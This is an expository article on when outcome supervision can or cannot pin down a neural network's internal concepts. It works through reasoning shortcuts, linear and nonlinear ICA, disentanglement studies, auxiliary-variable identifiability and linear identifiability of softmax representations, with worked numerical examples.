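# When outcome supervision can and cannot pin down a model's internal concepts

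## What does it mean for training to pin down a concept?

A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for each of its unobserved quantities, and unidentifiable if different values would produce exactly the same data. Machine learning researchers now apply this idea to neural networks, where the unobserved quantities are the internal variables a network computes between its input and its answer. People who train networks often check only the answer. Identifiability theory gives conditions under which a perfect record of right answers does or does not guarantee that the internal variables mean what the trainers suppose.

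*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car. A neural network turns each dashcam image into yes-or-no values for "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed rule outputs "stop" if either value is yes. Training checks only whether the stop-or-go output is correct. Suppose the network swaps the two values, so that a pedestrian switches on "red light" and a red light switches on "pedestrian". If only one is present, the rule still receives one yes and outputs "stop". If both or neither are present, the swap changes nothing. The output is therefore correct in all four possible scenes, and training cannot reveal the swap even if the images cover all of them. A network can also merge the two concepts, switching on "red light" for either and "pedestrian" for neither, and its outputs will still all be correct. Larger tasks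 can allow many more such assignments. These errors are visible only in the network's internal values, where an engineer checking why the car stopped for a pedestrian would find "red light" switched on.

In Marconato and colleagues' terminology, a model's concept extractor maps images to concepts, and its inference layer maps those concepts to the final label. A model has learned a reasoning shortcut when it assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still predicts every training label correctly.

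### Outcomes, steps and internal variables

The trainers in this example use outcome supervision, which scores only a model's final output (a label, an answer, a reward), not the steps or internal variables behind it. Process supervision also scores the intermediate steps. For language models that write out their reasoning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and a process reward as the sum of the scores for each step. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain where a verifier exists, as in mathematics and coding. They are also hard to game if the verifier is trustworthy, according to *VeriGate* (2026), whereas the models that score individual steps are themselves trained and can be biased.

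*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as a setting where the learner sees every intermediate state but has no labels for whether each step was valid, so all evidence about a step has to come through its effect on the outcome. Similarly, anyone can read the driving network's "pedestrian" value, but the training labels bear on that value only through the decision to stop or go.

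A ground-truth factor is an unobserved variable in the world that helps generate the data, such as whether a pedestrian is present. The mixing function turns the factors into observed data. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, write it as x = g(s), where s is the list of factors, x is the observation, and g is an unknown function that is smooth and invertible. A network then computes a representation h(x), the vector of its internal activations for that input. A concept is a variable that the model computes internally, such as one coordinate of the representation, and it may or may not match a factor. Applying g and then h gives a map h(g(s)) from the factors to the concepts. In the swapped driving network, this map exchanges two coordinates. Identifiability results describe which such maps are consistent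 with the training data.

### Equal data, equal parameters

In the textbook definition, given by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, a model is identifiable if any two parameter values that give the same distribution over observations are equal. They illustrate it with a coin. If the parameter is the probability of heads, unlimited flips reveal it, so the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. More flips or a better estimation method can't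 separate the two, because the model gives both the same distribution of flips.

The flips do determine the ratio of μ to σ, though, and a weaker definition of identifiability covers this case. A model is identifiable up to a class of changes if any two parameter values that fit the data equally well differ only by a change in that class. This class is called the model's indeterminacy. For the simulated coin, it consists of multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number. Nearly all identifiability results for neural networks take this weaker form, but they concern internal variables instead of parameters. They state that all models that fit unlimited data perfectly have the same internal variables, up to a specified class of changes. Under outcome supervision, the data are inputs paired with labels, so two models fit equally well if they give every training input the same label probabilities.

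### Two sources and two microphones

Statisticians met the problem of unidentifiable hidden variables decades ago, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount, in factor analysis, which models observations as noisy linear mixtures of hidden factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a close relative of that method, and its linear version is small enough to work by hand. Two microphones record two speakers, whose signals are s₁ and s₂:

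x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂

In matrix form this is x = As, where A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). An analyst wants to recover both A and the speakers' signals s from the recordings x₁ and x₂. This is impossible without further assumptions, because As equals (AQ)(Q⁻¹s) for every invertible matrix Q. ICA therefore assumes that the sources are statistically independent. For convenience, we also assume that each has mean zero and variance one.

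The order of the speakers cannot be determined by any analysis, because nothing in the recordings marks one speaker as first. The scale of each signal cannot be determined either, because a signal twice as loud through a microphone half as sensitive leaves the recording unchanged. Setting each signal's variance to one fixes the scale by convention but leaves the sign undetermined.

Rotating the signals gives a more serious alternative. Rotating the original pair by 45 degrees gives y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2. The recordings are then x₁ = (3y₁ − y₂)/√2 and x₂ = √2·y₁, which is a quite different account of the room, because the second microphone now picks up only one speaker. Like the original signals, the new ones have variance one and are uncorrelated. Both accounts imply variances of 5 and 2 for the recordings and a covariance of 3, so the analyst cannot choose between them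 by measuring correlations.

If the sources are Gaussian, the analyst cannot choose between the two accounts. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian variables depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, and a rotation preserves that distance. So y₁ and y₂ are also independent standard Gaussians, and both accounts predict identical recordings. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows that the same argument works for every angle and any number of sources.

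Other distributions give the rotation away. Let each source be uniform between −√3 and √3. When y₁ takes its largest possible value, √6, both sources must be at √3, which forces y₂ to be 0. The rotated signals are uncorrelated but dependent, so the analyst can reject them. A standard search method uses excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Forré derives its value for any mixture w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1: it is w₁⁴ times the excess kurtosis of s₁, plus w₂⁴ times that of s₂. With two sources of the same type, the formula gives:

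| Angle of the mixture | Uniform sources | Laplace sources (sharp peak, heavier tails) | Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (s₁ alone) | −1.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90° (s₂ alone) | −1.2 | 3 | 0 |

The excess kurtosis of a mixture is farthest from zero exactly where the mixture is a single source. Searching for these values fails for Gaussian sources because all their mixtures have zero excess kurtosis. The search can also fail when the sources are identifiable. For example, a variable that equals −a or a with probability 1/6 each, and 0 otherwise, has zero excess kurtosis but is not Gaussian.

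What matters is only that the sources are not Gaussian, and for two sources with smooth densities the proof takes a few lines. It is a special case of one by Hyvärinen and colleagues. Rotate the sources by an angle θ and suppose that the results, y₁ and y₂, are still independent. Their joint log density is then a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating it once with respect to each gives zero. Written in terms of the original sources, that mixed derivative is

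sin θ · cos θ · (ℓ₂″(s₂) − ℓ₁″(s₁))

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log densities of the sources and the double prime marks a second derivative. Either sin θ · cos θ is zero, in which case θ is a multiple of 90 degrees and the rotation only reorders the sources or flips their signs, or else ℓ₁″(s₁) equals ℓ₂″(s₂) for all values of s₁ and s₂. Two functions of unrelated variables can be equal everywhere only if both are constant, and a log density with a constant second derivative is Gaussian. So a rotation escapes detection only if both sources are Gaussian. The general theorem, which *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states for any number of sources, allows at most one Gaussian among them, and order and scale are then the only ambiguities left. All of this relies on linear mixing. With an unrestricted nonlinear mixing function, independence no longer suffices, whatever the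 distributions.

### From weights to functions

The obvious parameters of a neural network are its weights, but there are always other weights that produce the same outputs. A layer with two hidden neurons outputs a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂), where σ is the activation function. Swapping the neurons along with all their weights only reorders the terms, so the output is unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d neurons has d! such orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also have a continuous symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights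 by the same number, leaves the output unchanged.

These changes preserve the output for every possible input, so no such network is identifiable by the strict definition, whatever it has learned. Researchers therefore ask about the functions that the weights compute, in particular the function from inputs to representations. This function can still vary, because exchanging two neurons exchanges two coordinates of the hidden representation, and rescaling a neuron rescales its coordinate. As in linear ICA, a hidden layer of this type can be identified at best up to the order and scale of its coordinates.

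### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Saying that a network learns "the same internal variables" can mean that they match another network's variables or that they match the factors in the world. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two properties. Statistical identifiability holds if any two models that minimize the training loss have the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. Structural identifiability holds if every such model's representation equals the ground-truth factors, up to a simple change. Both definitions allow for a small error, and the paper uses them to prove results about the inner layers of practical networks.

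Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since two representations that both match the factors must match each other. The reverse is not true, as Nelson and colleagues show with ordinary regression. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. The best line is y = x − 1/6. Every analyst with enough data will find it, so the fit is reproducible. But it does not match the true relation. At x = 2, the line gives about 1.83, while the true value is 4. The fit does identify the straight line nearest to the true curve, but an analyst could not learn from repeating it that the true relation is curved.

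The driving network can fail in the same way. Its inductive bias (whatever in the architecture or training procedure favours some solutions over others that fit equally well) might lead every run to merge pedestrians with red lights. Ten runs would then all learn the same wrong concept of "red light". Agreement between runs is much easier to test than structural identifiability, since it takes only two trained models and a set of inputs, while testing structural identifiability requires some independent access to the factors.

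### When a symmetry is harmless

Every result so far leaves some class of changes open, so its value depends on whether those changes matter. An indeterminacy is a harmless symmetry if the change does not affect the intended use of the concepts, or if someone can undo it with information they actually have.

It is usually acceptable for training to leave the order of the concepts undetermined. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that concepts learned without labels are anonymous, so users have to work out afterwards which is which. If each concept corresponds to exactly one factor, a standard matching algorithm recovers the pairing from annotated examples, and the user can then rename the concepts. A change of sign or scale is similar. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a network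 could record an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left. Neither direction is more correct, and a user who knows which one the network uses loses nothing. Nonlinear ICA leaves more undetermined, because an unknown invertible function may distort each factor separately. This distortion loses no information about the factor, but it can matter to a user who needs distances. For example, a network that encodes the cube of a car's speed ranks speeds correctly but distorts the gaps between them.

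Rotation is different because it mixes the concepts. Write p for "pedestrian" and r for "red light", each 0 or 1, and suppose that the network computes c₁ = (p + r)/√2 and c₂ = (r − p)/√2. A pedestrian alone gives c₁ ≈ 0.71, and so does a red light alone, so nobody can tell from c₁ which one is present. If an engineer sets c₁ to zero in a scene with one pedestrian and no red light, the result is p = 0.5 and r = −0.5, so the edit changes both concepts. The rotation is harmful when someone must read or change one concept alone and lacks enough labelled scenes to estimate the angle and undo it. It does no harm if both coordinates are only fed into a further linear layer, which can absorb the rotation.

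By this test, the swap in the driving example is a borderline case. It only reorders the concepts, and since "pedestrian or red light" is the same condition as "red light or pedestrian", the swapped network satisfies the formal definition of correct concepts that Bortolotti and colleagues use. The swap is dangerous because the rule supplied the concepts' names in advance, and people tend to trust those names. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the network to an ambulance, with a new rule that permits driving through red lights in an emergency. Under that rule, the swapped network would send the ambulance towards pedestrians. A few labelled images would have revealed the swap, and an engineer could then have exchanged the two names. The same images would also reveal a network that had merged the two concepts, but renaming could not repair it, because one value stands for both concepts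 and the other carries no information about either.

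## Why can observations alone not reveal the hidden factors?

Labelling images is expensive, so an engineer might instead train a network to explain unlabelled footage as a mixture of independent factors. If the mixture is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian, linear ICA recovers the real factors up to order and scale. But images are not linear mixtures of their contents, and if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, this approach cannot identify the real factors, whatever their distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that infinitely many solutions then always exist, and that they differ by much more than order and scale.

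### A twist that leaves no trace

Suppose an observation x = g(s) comes from two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each with a smooth density that is positive on an interval. Three steps turn these sources into a different pair that fits the data equally well.

1. **Make each source Gaussian.** A variable's distribution function F gives the probability of a value at or below a given point. Applying F₁ to s₁ itself yields a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function Φ turns that number into a standard Gaussian value, z₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(s₁)). The same recipe turns s₂ into z₂.
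2. **Rotate by an angle that depends on the radius.** Turn the point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle α(r), where r is its distance from the origin. As with Gaussian sources in linear ICA, all directions on any circle around the origin are equally likely. They remain equally likely if the whole circle turns by one angle, even when each circle has its own angle. The rotated values z₁′ and z₂′ are therefore independent standard Gaussians too.
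3. **Turn back.** Undo the first step with s₁′ = F₁⁻¹(Φ(z₁′)) and s₂′ = F₂⁻¹(Φ(z₂′)).

The new sources are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones. The procedure is reversible because rotation preserves r, so anyone who knows α can find the angle by which each point was rotated and turn it back. If a is the whole map from s to s′, a rival model with sources s′ and mixing function g′(s′) = g(a⁻¹(s′)) always produces the same observation as the original model.

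For example, let both sources be uniform between 0 and 1, so that F(s) = s, and let the angle be 45° times r². If the sources are 0.841 and 0.5, their Gaussian values are 1 and 0, so r² is 1 and the point turns by 45° to (0.707, 0.707). Since Φ(0.707) is 0.760, both new sources equal 0.760. In each of the other rows of the table, only one of the original sources changes.

| Original sources | Gaussian values | Angle | After rotation | New sources |
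|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.841, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 45° | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.760, 0.760) |
| (0.841, 0.841) | (1, 1) | 90° | (−1, 1) | (0.159, 0.841) |
| (0.921, 0.5) | (1.414, 0) | 90° | (0, 1.414) | (0.5, 0.921) |

Raising the second original source from 0.5 to 0.841 changes both new sources, and so does raising the first from 0.841 to 0.921. Each new source is therefore a mix of both originals, but we could not tell which account is correct from the recordings, however many we had.

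Even a constant angle would have prevented the analyst from identifying these uniform sources. With linear mixing and two Gaussian sources of variance one, only one angle was unknown, and a few labelled scenes could determine it. The indeterminacy is larger here because the angle can vary with the radius. Every smooth function α gives another solution, and these twists are only one family among many.

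Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan overlooked this freedom in a theorem they posted in 2021. They assumed that the factors fill a box, meaning that every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others, and concluded that only the factors' order and a separate distortion of each remained undetermined. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) refuted the theorem in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*. They took factors spread evenly over a square and twisted the points inside a disc that fits within it. The twist fades to nothing at the disc's edge and leaves the rest of the square unchanged, so the new factors fill the same square just as evenly. In a revised version, Wang and Jordan added an assumption that restricts how two representations may relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues object that nobody yet knows what this assumption requires of the process that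 generates the data.

### The Darmois construction

The twist starts from the true sources and distorts them. Another counterexample can be built from the recordings alone, so an analyst could produce it by accident. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* traces this second construction to the statistician Georges Darmois (1951) and to Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 paper.

The analyst first converts one recording, x₁, into a uniform variable by applying its distribution function, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). The analyst then ranks x₂ among all the second recordings that could accompany this x₁, which gives y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). This rank is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so y₂ is independent of y₁. With more recordings, the analyst ranks each one given all those before it.

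Suppose that two speakers' signals are uniform between 0 and 1, one microphone records their sum, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and the other records only the second speaker, x₂ = s₂. When the sum is at most 1, the probability of a smaller sum is half its square, and s₂ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and the sum. The construction therefore gives

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and y₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂)

For signals of 0.2 and 0.6, y₁ and y₂ are 0.32 and 0.75; for signals of 0.6 and 0.2, they are 0.32 and 0.25. The supposed source y₁ is the sum of the two signals on a different scale. Linear ICA would have separated these two uniform signals, but nonlinear unmixing also allows this wrong answer, which passes every test of independence.

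Starting from the other microphone would make x₂ a source instead. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that independence alone would thus let an analyst call any observed variable an independent component, which is absurd. The construction yields independent components even when the true sources depend on each other, so finding such components is not evidence that the true sources are independent.

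### Twelve thousand models without labels

Machine learning researchers ran into the same problem in work on disentanglement, which aims for a representation where changing one ground-truth factor changes only one coordinate. In the late 2010s, the leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The variants added penalties that push those numbers towards independence.

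*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this cannot work in general. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the factors' joint distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. The proof also converts the factors to Gaussian variables, but then applies a fixed orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. For two Gaussian variables z₁ and z₂, one such matrix produces 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ and −0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂. Both sets of factors generate the same images. A method that uses only images can't distinguish them, so a representation that separates one set must entangle the other.

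The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, so the inductive biases of real networks might still favour the right factors on real images. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven data sets of simple images, such as flat shapes and rendered cars. A random seed sets the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a poor setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

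The researchers also could not pick out the good runs without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately the decoder rebuilt the images, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. They then tried choosing settings on one labeled data set and using them on another. When the measure of disentanglement changed as well, the transferred settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

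Runs that differ so much in score can hardly have learned the same representation up to order and scale, so these models seem to have lacked even statistical identifiability. Imperfect training may explain some of the spread, and the images were much simpler than photographs. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusion. They also found that different scores do not always identify the same representations as disentangled.

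In their 2018 study, Locatello and colleagues called on researchers to state their inductive biases and supervision openly, and suggested using grouped observations, interaction or time structure. Later work has supplied the missing information in several ways. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (Morioka and Hyvärinen, 2024) relies on knowing which observed variables belong together, for example because they come from the same sensor. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) and *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) restrict the mixing function, and other researchers use interventions or paired views. The first general solution, which uses a side variable, appeared two years before the 2018 study.

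### Time segments as free labels

An auxiliary variable is an observed variable, such as a time segment or class label, that changes the distribution of the hidden factors. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) gave the first general identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA, using time segments as the auxiliary variable.

Suppose each speaker is louder in some minutes of a recording than in others. In time-contrastive learning, the analyst cuts the recording into segments and labels every data point with its segment number, so nobody has to annotate the data by hand. A neural network then learns to predict that number. Its last hidden layer computes a representation h(x), and a linear classifier on top turns h(x) into segment probabilities. After training, the analyst discards the classifier and keeps h.

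The proof explains why guessing the time should separate the speakers. In the simplest case, the log density of source i in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) minus a normalising constant. The function q is the same in every segment, and only the number λᵢ(τ) changes. For a Gaussian source with mean zero, q(s) is −s²/2 and λ is one divided by the variance. Adding up the sources gives the log density of an observation:

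log p_τ(x) = λ₁(τ)q(s₁) + … + λₙ(τ)q(sₙ) + log |det J(x)| − log Z(τ)

Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the true unmixing function, and Z(τ) collects the normalising constants. The term with J(x) may be extremely complicated, but it is identical in every segment, so subtracting the log density for segment 1 removes it. By Bayes' rule, the difference that remains is also the log odds of segment τ against segment 1, if the segments are equally long. A classifier with unlimited data and capacity learns those log odds exactly, and by design it computes them as a linear function of h(x). Equating the two expressions for all segments gives

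L q(s) = W h(x) + β

where row τ of L contains the differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1), W contains the classifier's weights and β is a vector of constants. If the n columns of L are linearly independent, these equations fix q(s) as a linear function of h(x). Only linear mixing remains, and linear ICA can undo it, because the q(sᵢ) are independent and cannot be Gaussian (q has a maximum value, and a Gaussian variable has none). For sources whose variance changes, q discards the sign, but Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the invertibility of the mixing determines it. Each source is then identifiable up to order and a monotonic distortion.

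With two Gaussian sources, three segments can be enough to separate them. Suppose both variances are 1 in the first segment. In the second, only the variance of s₁ falls to 1/2, and in the third, only the variance of s₂ does. The log odds of the second segment against the first are −s₁²/2 plus a constant, so a perfect classifier has to compute s₁² separately from s₂. Comparing the third segment with the first isolates s₂² in the same way.

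If both variances fall together, to 1/2 in the second segment and 1/3 in the third, all the log odds depend only on s₁² + s₂², the squared radius, which the twist preserves. More segments of this kind would not help, because the two sources would still have equal variances and every direction would remain equally likely. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) proves more generally that the twist is undetectable under any labelled changes that preserve this symmetry. To rule out the twist, the side variable has to affect the factors differently.

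Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on 20 artificial sources mixed by a neural network. It recovered q(s) reasonably well when the mixing was nonlinear, while the methods they compared it with failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more layers of mixing. They also trained it on magnetic recordings of nine people's brains at rest. The resulting features were better than those of the other methods at predicting whether a person was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus in a separate session. This shows that the features are useful, but it can't confirm that they match real sources of brain activity, because nobody knows what those sources are.

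### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built an auxiliary variable u into a VAE. An ordinary VAE gives its factors one fixed distribution, so a transformation can always replace them with different factors that fit the observations equally well. In the identifiable version, or iVAE, the factors' distribution depends on u, and the factors are independent given u. The theory also allows noise in the observations and fewer factors than observed variables.

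In this model, u can change a factor's distribution only through k functions of the factor, called its sufficient statistics. If u changes only the variance of a Gaussian factor s with mean zero, the single statistic is s², so k is 1. If u changes both the mean and the variance, the statistics are s and s², so k is 2. Each statistic has a parameter λ that depends on u, so n factors have nk parameters.

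The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u. One of them, u₀, is a reference point, and the nk lists of parameter changes from u₀ to the other values must be linearly independent. This diversity condition ensures that the side variable varies in enough independent directions to constrain every dimension of the representation. Two factors with changing variances need three values of u, and ten factors with changing means and variances need 21. An earlier theorem, which Lyu and Fu restate, does not assume sufficient statistics and needs 2n + 1 values for n factors.

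To see what each assumption contributes, suppose that two models give the same distribution of observations for every value of u.

- **Well-behaved noise.** The Fourier transform of the noise density must be nonzero almost everywhere. Dividing by it shows that the two models also agree on the observations without noise.
- **One-to-one mixing.** Each noise-free observation then comes from a single set of factors, so its density is the density of those factors times a term for how the mixing stretches space.
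- **Independence given u, with k statistics per factor.** The part of the log density in which u and the factors interact becomes a sum of nk products. Each product multiplies a parameter that depends only on u by a statistic that depends only on one factor.
- **Enough different values of u.** Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the others removes the stretching term and leaves nk linear equations in the nk statistics. Because the parameter changes are linearly independent, the equations have a unique solution, T(s) = A T̃(s̃) + c. Here T(s) lists the statistics of one model's factors, T̃(s̃) lists those of the other's, A is a matrix and c is a constant vector.
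- **No redundant statistics.** If the statistics are linearly independent, A is invertible, so neither model has lost information that the other retains.

The matrix A could still mix the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues rule this out for k of 2 or more by adding smoothness conditions. They differentiate the solution with respect to two different factors. This mixed derivative is zero for a statistic of a single true factor, which forces each learned factor to depend on just one true factor. For k = 1, they require a non-monotonic statistic, such as s².

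Neither result covers an ordinary shift in means. If u changes only the means of Gaussian factors with equal, fixed variances, an analyst can rotate the factors and their means together without changing the distribution of the observations, no matter how many values u takes. The required number of values is therefore only a minimum, and how u changes the factors' distribution also matters.

In simulations with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points each, iVAE recovered the factors with an average correlation above 0.95 between true and recovered values. An ordinary VAE and two of its disentangling variants failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also tested a case where the mean of one observed variable shifted so much between segments that this variable alone almost revealed the segment. Time-contrastive learning then classified segments very accurately without unmixing the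 factors. The proof requires exact log odds for every observation, a much stronger condition than high accuracy. iVAE, which models the observations themselves, still recovered the factors.

These guarantees assume unlimited data. With finite data, small estimation errors would become large errors in the factors if the parameter changes were only barely independent. Lyu and Fu proved for a related contrastive method that the remaining mixing between factors shrinks as the sample grows. The iVAE theorem also does not cover discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues had claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

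### When the side variable is a label

Time-contrastive learning is ordinary classification with segment numbers in place of human labels. A label from a supervised task can therefore also act as an auxiliary variable, if the factors are independent within each class. This condition fails when a rule computes the label from the factors. For example, a rule might label a scene "stop" if it has a pedestrian or a red light. Even if pedestrians and red lights occur independently overall, they are dependent among the "stop" scenes, because a "stop" scene without a pedestrian must have a red light.

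Stop-or-go labels also take too few values. Two values provide one difference, which is enough for one factor with one statistic. A label with 1,000 classes provides 999 differences, enough for 499 factors with two statistics each, a mean and a variance, if the classes shift these in independent directions. These counts only illustrate the difficulty, because the theorems concern continuous factors, while pedestrians and red lights are yes-or-no factors.

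## When do labels determine what a network represents?

Auxiliary-variable theorems compare a network's concepts with the factors in the world, so they need assumptions about those factors. A label that follows a rule breaks one of these assumptions. We can compare two networks without making them. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if the labels are varied enough, networks with the same label probabilities have the same last-layer representation, up to an invertible linear map. This is a form of statistical identifiability, since it concerns agreement between training runs.

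### Two networks with the same outputs

The theorem covers models that turn a representation into label probabilities with a softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible labels y′. The representation f(x) consists of the M numbers that the network computes just before its final linear layer, and g(y) consists of the M weights that the final layer holds for label y. Most image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, where x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

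Suppose that two networks, (f, g) and (f\*, g\*), give every input the same label probabilities. The proof has four steps.

1. **Take ratios.** Divide the probability of a label y by that of a reference label y₀. The sum in the denominator is the same for both labels, so it cancels.
2. **Take logs.** The log of the ratio is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). The other network has the same probabilities, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f\*(x)·(g\*(y) − g\*(y₀)) for every input x.
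3. **Stack the equations.** Choose M labels other than y₀ and write down one equation for each. If the rows of L and L\* are the M differences between weight vectors, the result is L f(x) = L\* f\*(x).
4. **Invert.** If both matrices are invertible, then f(x) = L⁻¹L\* f\*(x). Neither matrix depends on x, so a single linear map converts one representation into the other for all inputs.

The proof for time-contrastive learning subtracts a reference class in the same way, but compares the network with the true log odds rather than with a second network.

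For example, suppose two networks have two-dimensional representations and three labels. Let the weight differences be (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the second. If an image has log odds of 2 and 1 against the reference label, the first network must represent it as (2, 1) and the second as (1.5, 0.5). If another image has log odds of −1 and 3, the representations must be (−1, 3) and (1, −2). In both cases, the first network's coordinates are the sum and the difference of the second's.

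An invertible linear map preserves some useful properties. If a weighted sum of coordinates tracks pedestrians in one network, some weighted sum tracks them equally well in the second. But the map can change angles and distances. It can also mix coordinates, as a rotation does, so what an engineer learns about one coordinate in the first network may not hold for the same coordinate in the second.

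### How many labels are enough?

The last step of the proof requires M linearly independent weight differences, which is the diversity condition for labels. K labels give K − 1 differences from the reference, so K must be at least M + 1. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a 768-dimensional representation and about 50,000 output tokens, so it has far more differences than the 768 required. A yes-or-no label gives only one difference, however wide the network is.

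The table shows two stop-or-go networks that illustrate what a yes-or-no label leaves undetermined. Each has a two-dimensional representation and final-layer weights of (1, 0) for "stop" and (0, 0) for "go", so the log odds of "stop" equal the first coordinate.

| Scene | Network A | Network B | Probability of "stop" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 5% |
| Pedestrian only | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 95% |
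| Red light only | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | 95% |
| Pedestrian and red light | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 95% |

The second coordinate detects pedestrians in network A and red lights in network B. No function converts A's representation into B's, because A gives a pedestrian the same representation with or without a red light and B does not. A third network could use this coordinate to record the weather. The labels fix only the first coordinate, which represents "pedestrian or red light", the same condition the labels express.

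Having M + 1 labels is necessary for diversity but doesn't guarantee it. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three tokens in two dimensions, whose weights are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences from the first token are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line. Changing the first coordinate of the representation adds the same amount to all three scores, so the probabilities stay the same. The paper adds a cosine wave to that coordinate, which leaves the network's predictions identical, but no linear map can turn the new representation back into the original.

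Roeder and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because weights drawn at random satisfy the condition with probability one if there are enough labels. This argument is convincing for a network's initial weights but less so for trained weights, since training could push the weights of similar labels close together. The differences between the labels' weights might then be independent, but so close to dependent that two networks with nearly identical outputs could have very different representations.

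### The 2020 experiments

Real training runs never produce exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close the representations of ordinary networks come to being linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two representations correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the representations and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

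Their first test had 18 classes and a two-dimensional representation, so there were 17 differences and only two were needed. They fitted one network to an artificial data set and used its predictions as the labels for two new networks of the same design, so the new networks could fit the labels perfectly. The correlation between the two reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps, and the best linear map closely aligned their representations.

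In a second test, networks saw the top part of a small photograph and had to pick out the matching bottom part from among distractors. Their representations became more alike with longer training, more data, and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

The largest test compared four published versions of GPT-2 that differ in depth and width. The researchers ran about 2,000 sentences through each version and recorded the representations at the last layer and three earlier ones. Before computing correlations, they kept only the directions in which each representation varied most, because noisy directions can produce high correlations by chance. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across the four versions than the earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. Similar architecture and training could account for some of the resemblance,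 but they would not obviously explain why it was stronger in the last layer.

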